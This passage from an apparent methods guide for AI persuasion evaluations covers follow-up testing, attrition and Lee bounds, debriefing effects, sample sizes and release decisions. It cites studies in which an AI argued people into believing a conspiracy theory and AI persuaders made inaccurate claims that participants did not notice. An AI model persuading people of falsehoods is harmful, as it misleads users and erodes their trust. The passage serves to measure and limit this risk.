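To check for this, the evaluator can randomly select some people in the cue-after and control groups to skip the first-day test and answer only after a month. If the cue-after group's lead over the control group at one month is larger among these people than among those who took both tests, the early answers probably limited how much the later ones changed.

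Mixing the two procedures has some precedent, since Pratkanis and colleagues mention that only half of the participants in Gruder's study answered both times. Kumkale and Albarracín found no significant difference between studies that tested the same people repeatedly and studies that tested different people each time. But only about 15% of their data sets used different people, so this is weak evidence that repeated testing is harmless.

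Testing different people at each time point would avoid the problem but require many more participants. A test that needs about 290 people per group when everyone answers twice would need about 1,005 when half answer on the first day and half later. Asking the same people twice requires fewer participants because it cancels out some of the lasting differences between people.

The rating participants give before the conversation could also influence their later answers. Collecting it several days earlier, among questions on other subjects, would make it harder to remember, but some people would then drop out before the experiment began.

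### People who do not return

Almost a third of participants did not return for the longest follow-up of AI persuasion. Dropout can bias a comparison between groups, so the first check is whether return rates differ between them.

A warning might affect those rates by making people feel tricked. *Unringing the bell*, a study of debriefing after a false-memory experiment, reports that 101 of 123 participants answered a survey three days later, and suggests that those who felt more aggrieved by the deception may have been less likely to respond.

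Evidence from AI disclosures is more reassuring, at least within one session. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 6.3% of people who saw no disclosure left before the end, compared with 8.2% and 8.1% in the two groups that saw one. Only 5 of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card quit while it was on the screen. But finishing a session is easier than returning a month later, so a warning could still affect who comes back.

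Equal return rates are not enough, because one group could lose supporters of free buses while another loses the same number of opponents. In the moral-judgment study, six of the 53 participants dropped out. They did not differ significantly from the rest by gender, but a test with only six dropouts could miss a large difference. Comparing the first-day opinions of dropouts with those of people who returned, as Pratkanis and colleagues did within each group, would also be more useful.

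Reweighting can correct for recorded differences between the people who return and those who don't. Suppose half of the people under 30 return, compared with 80% of those over 50. Each younger person who returns counts as 2 people (1 / 0.5), and each older person as 1.25 (1 / 0.8), which restores the original balance of ages. The weights should also account for opinions before and right after the conversation. They cannot correct for anything unrecorded, such as annoyance with the researchers.

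Lee bounds, a common method, show how much unrecorded differences between the people who return in each group could change the measured effect. The method trims the group with the higher return rate. Suppose 400 of 500 people return in the control group but only 350 of 500 in the cue group. The evaluator removes the 50 control participants with the highest ratings and calculates the effect, then puts them back, removes the 50 with the lowest ratings and calculates it again. The true effect for people who would return whichever group they were in should lie between the two results, apart from sampling error. This assumes that the cue never makes anyone more likely to return.

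These bounds can be too wide to be useful. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, the bounds would extend 5.9 points on either side of the original estimate. If 390 people in the cue group returned instead of 350, that distance would shrink to about 1.5 points. Reminders and a larger payment for the last survey may therefore help the study more than any later correction.

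Hackenburg and colleagues used all three methods in their 2026 comparison of AI and human persuaders, and the AI still changed attitudes more. They also calculated Lee bounds to account for the 3.5% to 5.0% of people who left the original sessions before giving a final answer. This dropout was uneven in two of the four studies, but the AI was more persuasive even at the lower bounds.

### News and reminders between tests

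The control group has to answer on every test date so that the evaluator can subtract the effect of outside events, such as a bus strike. All four groups should also hold their conversations during the same period, because a control group that finished a month before the others would have seen different news by its three-month test.

Fixed delays also make results easier to interpret. In the 2026 comparison of AI and human persuaders, the attitude study with a five-month delay used different human persuaders from the two attitude studies with a ten-month delay, so time alone might not explain a difference between their results.

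A control group cannot remove every effect of the news. People who heard the AI's case might interpret a strike differently from people who did not, which would make the message appear to gain or lose influence. Repeating the study at another time or on another topic would show whether the pattern depends on one event.

The follow-up can revive distrust by reminding people of the warning. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, listed in Kumkale and Albarracín's table of studies, agreement fell by d = 0.21 when people were reminded of the source just before the delayed test and rose by d = 0.11 when they were not. The confidence intervals overlap, so the experiment is only suggestive.

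*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes videos that teach people to spot manipulative language, and later "booster" videos that refresh the lesson. A follow-up that mentions the earlier warning might similarly restore its protection, which is another reason for caution.

Pratkanis and colleagues took several steps to avoid this. They placed the questions about the four-day week among questions on other topics and collected telephone numbers under the pretext of an unrelated task. The interviewers who called six weeks later did not know which group each student had been in. They asked for opinions first and then tested memory of the warning, starting with where the student had recently heard about the topic and ending with what the editor's note had said.

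An online evaluator could do much the same by giving the follow-up a general title and asking about several policies. But if the invitation comes from the same account on a recruitment site, some people will probably make the connection. Using another account is a further deception, which an ethics board would have to approve. It may not always be necessary, since Kumkale and Albarracín report that in about half of the older data sets, researchers presented the follow-up as a different study in a different setting, and that the similarity of the settings made no significant difference to the results.

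### Debriefing as a discounting cue

After a persuasion experiment, researchers usually explain its purpose and correct any misleading claims. This debrief comes after the message and gives people a reason to distrust it, so it may act as a discounting cue. If evaluators debrief everyone on the first day, no message-only group remains for the delayed post-test.

The next table shows how this could affect the bus study, using the numbers from the earlier worked example but with the debrief in place of the strong warning.

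| Date | Effect if the debrief comes after the last test | Effect if the debrief comes on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Same day, before any debrief | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| One week | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| One month | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Three months | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With an early debrief, the evaluator would conclude that 37% of the effect remained after a week, when 92% would have remained without it. The effect would then appear to grow between the first week and the first month, a sleeper effect caused by the debrief.

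Published AI studies commonly debrief participants in the same session, as Akbulut and colleagues, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, and Hackenburg and colleagues (in the petition study) did. The debrief does not affect ratings already given, but if researchers contact the same people again, it may have caused part of any apparent decay.

A debrief can easily be strong enough to have this effect. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), some participants talked with an AI that argued for a conspiracy theory and then received a corrective debrief. The AI raised belief by about 13 points, and the debrief then lowered it by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. But the study measured belief after the debrief only in the group that had heard the case for the conspiracy, so there was no control for the effect of answering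 again. The measurement was also taken on the same day, so it cannot show whether the correction lasted.

Two studies outside AI persuasion suggest that corrections can last at least a few days. In *Debriefing works*, participants received a detailed debrief after a study of fake news. A week later, fewer remembered the invented events, and belief in the stories had fallen. Participants also rated the debunked stories as less believable than fake stories they had not seen before, which suggests that the decline was more than ordinary forgetting. Most people who still remembered a debunked event no longer believed it had happened. In *Unringing the bell*, very few participants still held a false memory or belief three days after the debrief. Neither study followed people long enough to rule out the false memories or beliefs returning later.

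Postponing the debrief would keep the groups distinct. Pratkanis and colleagues waited until the end of the telephone call six weeks later to explain the purpose of their experiment. Their message opposed the four-day working week, and holding that opinion for six weeks was unlikely to harm a student. Leaving someone with a false belief about a medicine or a vaccine for three months would be much harder to justify.

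This problem also arises with ordinary policy topics. The AI systems in the 2026 comparison with human persuaders made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. How strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants who leave without a debrief may therefore believe false claims without suspecting it.

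US institutional review boards, which oversee the ethics of research on people, require debriefing statements. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* reports this requirement, but also that there is little evidence that debriefs work and that experiments with harmful content can leave participants worse off than before. An immediate debrief therefore meets the requirement but may not undo the harm, and a delayed post-test is one of the few ways to check whether it did.

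The choice should depend on what people might do in the meantime. For conspiracy theories, health claims and elections that are close, the evaluator should debrief at once, accept that later scores measure the message plus the debrief, and label them that way. For a topic like free buses, a review board might reasonably allow a delay under certain conditions:

- Participants agree at the start to a later contact and know that they will receive a full explanation then.
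- The evaluator checks the AI's claims and corrects serious errors on the first day, without revealing that the AI was trying to persuade.
- Everyone receives the debrief straight after their own last test, so the one-week participants wait only a week.
- People who miss the follow-up receive the debrief anyway.

Early corrections are a compromise because a person who learns that the AI made a mistake may trust it less. Both the message-only and cue groups should receive them so that the warning remains the main difference between the groups.

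The evaluator could also measure the debrief's influence directly by randomly assigning extra message-only participants to a debrief either on the first day or after the last test, then comparing the two groups' opinions at one month. The difference would show how much an early debrief distorts follow-ups and whether its correction still has an effect.

### How many people the design needs

The number of people needed per group depends on the smallest effect the evaluator wants to detect:

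n = 2 × 2(1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the changes in the cue and control groups, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, and r is the correlation between people's first-day and later ratings. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d.

With a correlation of 0.42, the average in the 2004 meta-analysis, detecting a d of 0.25 requires about 290 people who complete both tests (2 × 1.16 × 7.85 / 0.0625). The table also allows for 30% attrition, close to the loss in the longest AI follow-up.

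| Difference in change (d) | In points, if the standard deviation is 25 | Completers per group | Recruits per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.25 | About 290 | About 415 |
| 0.17 | 4.25 | About 630 | About 900 |
| 0.08 | 2 | About 2,845 | About 4,065 |

The top row uses the average rise that Kumkale and Albarracín found under favourable conditions, and the middle row subtracts the drift in their control groups from that average. A study with 290 completers per group would have only about a 47% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17. The bottom row uses the average rise across all their discounting-cue groups, without subtracting drift.

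These numbers are for one later date. With four groups and different people on each of the three later dates, the full design would need about 5,000 recruits to detect a difference of 0.25. The delayed-only participants would add about 830, enough to detect a severe effect of repeated testing but not a mild one. Detecting a difference of 0.17 would take about 12,600 people altogether. That is a large study, but Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people and the petition experiments included 14,779.

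An evaluator with less money could keep the message-only, cue-after and control groups and test them again only after a month. This would take about 1,250 recruits to detect a difference of 0.25, or 2,700 to detect one of 0.17. The evaluator would learn nothing about early warnings or the shape of the persistence curve.

The correlation is worth checking in a pilot. For d = 0.25, a correlation of 0.22 would raise the requirement to about 390 completers per group, and a correlation of 0.82 would lower it to about 90. Averaging several questions usually makes ratings more consistent, and Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three in the 2026 comparison with human persuaders.

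### When a release decision cannot wait

If a company can't hold back a model for three months to see whether people change their minds again, it could release the model based on immediate scores and describe them as provisional. It should report the message-only score alongside the score with a warning, because an argument may be strong even if it scores low with a warning. A one-week test might also fit into the schedule. This approach adds little delay, but the company won't know whether the effect or the safeguard will last.

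Persistence curves from earlier models can provide a rough forecast. Suppose a new model moves opinion by 12 points on the first day. If 26% to 42% of that effect remained after a month, as in earlier political studies, it would be about 3 to 5 points. The stated range should be wider, to allow for error in the new score and for differences between models, topics and participants. The forecast also assumes that the new model's influence fades much as earlier models' influence did, so it cannot reveal a model whose influence lasts unusually long. Curves from studies without a strong warning also don't show what will happen when a warning's effect fades.

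The remaining option is to start the follow-up before release and publish it afterwards. The results then come too late to protect people who use the model in the meantime, and the company may be reluctant to restrict a product that customers already depend on. It can reduce the risk of inaction by announcing in advance when the results will appear and what it will do if they are worse than expected. For example, it could promise to strengthen a warning if its protective effect falls by more than half within a month, or to limit political conversations if the average effect after a month exceeds 5 points.
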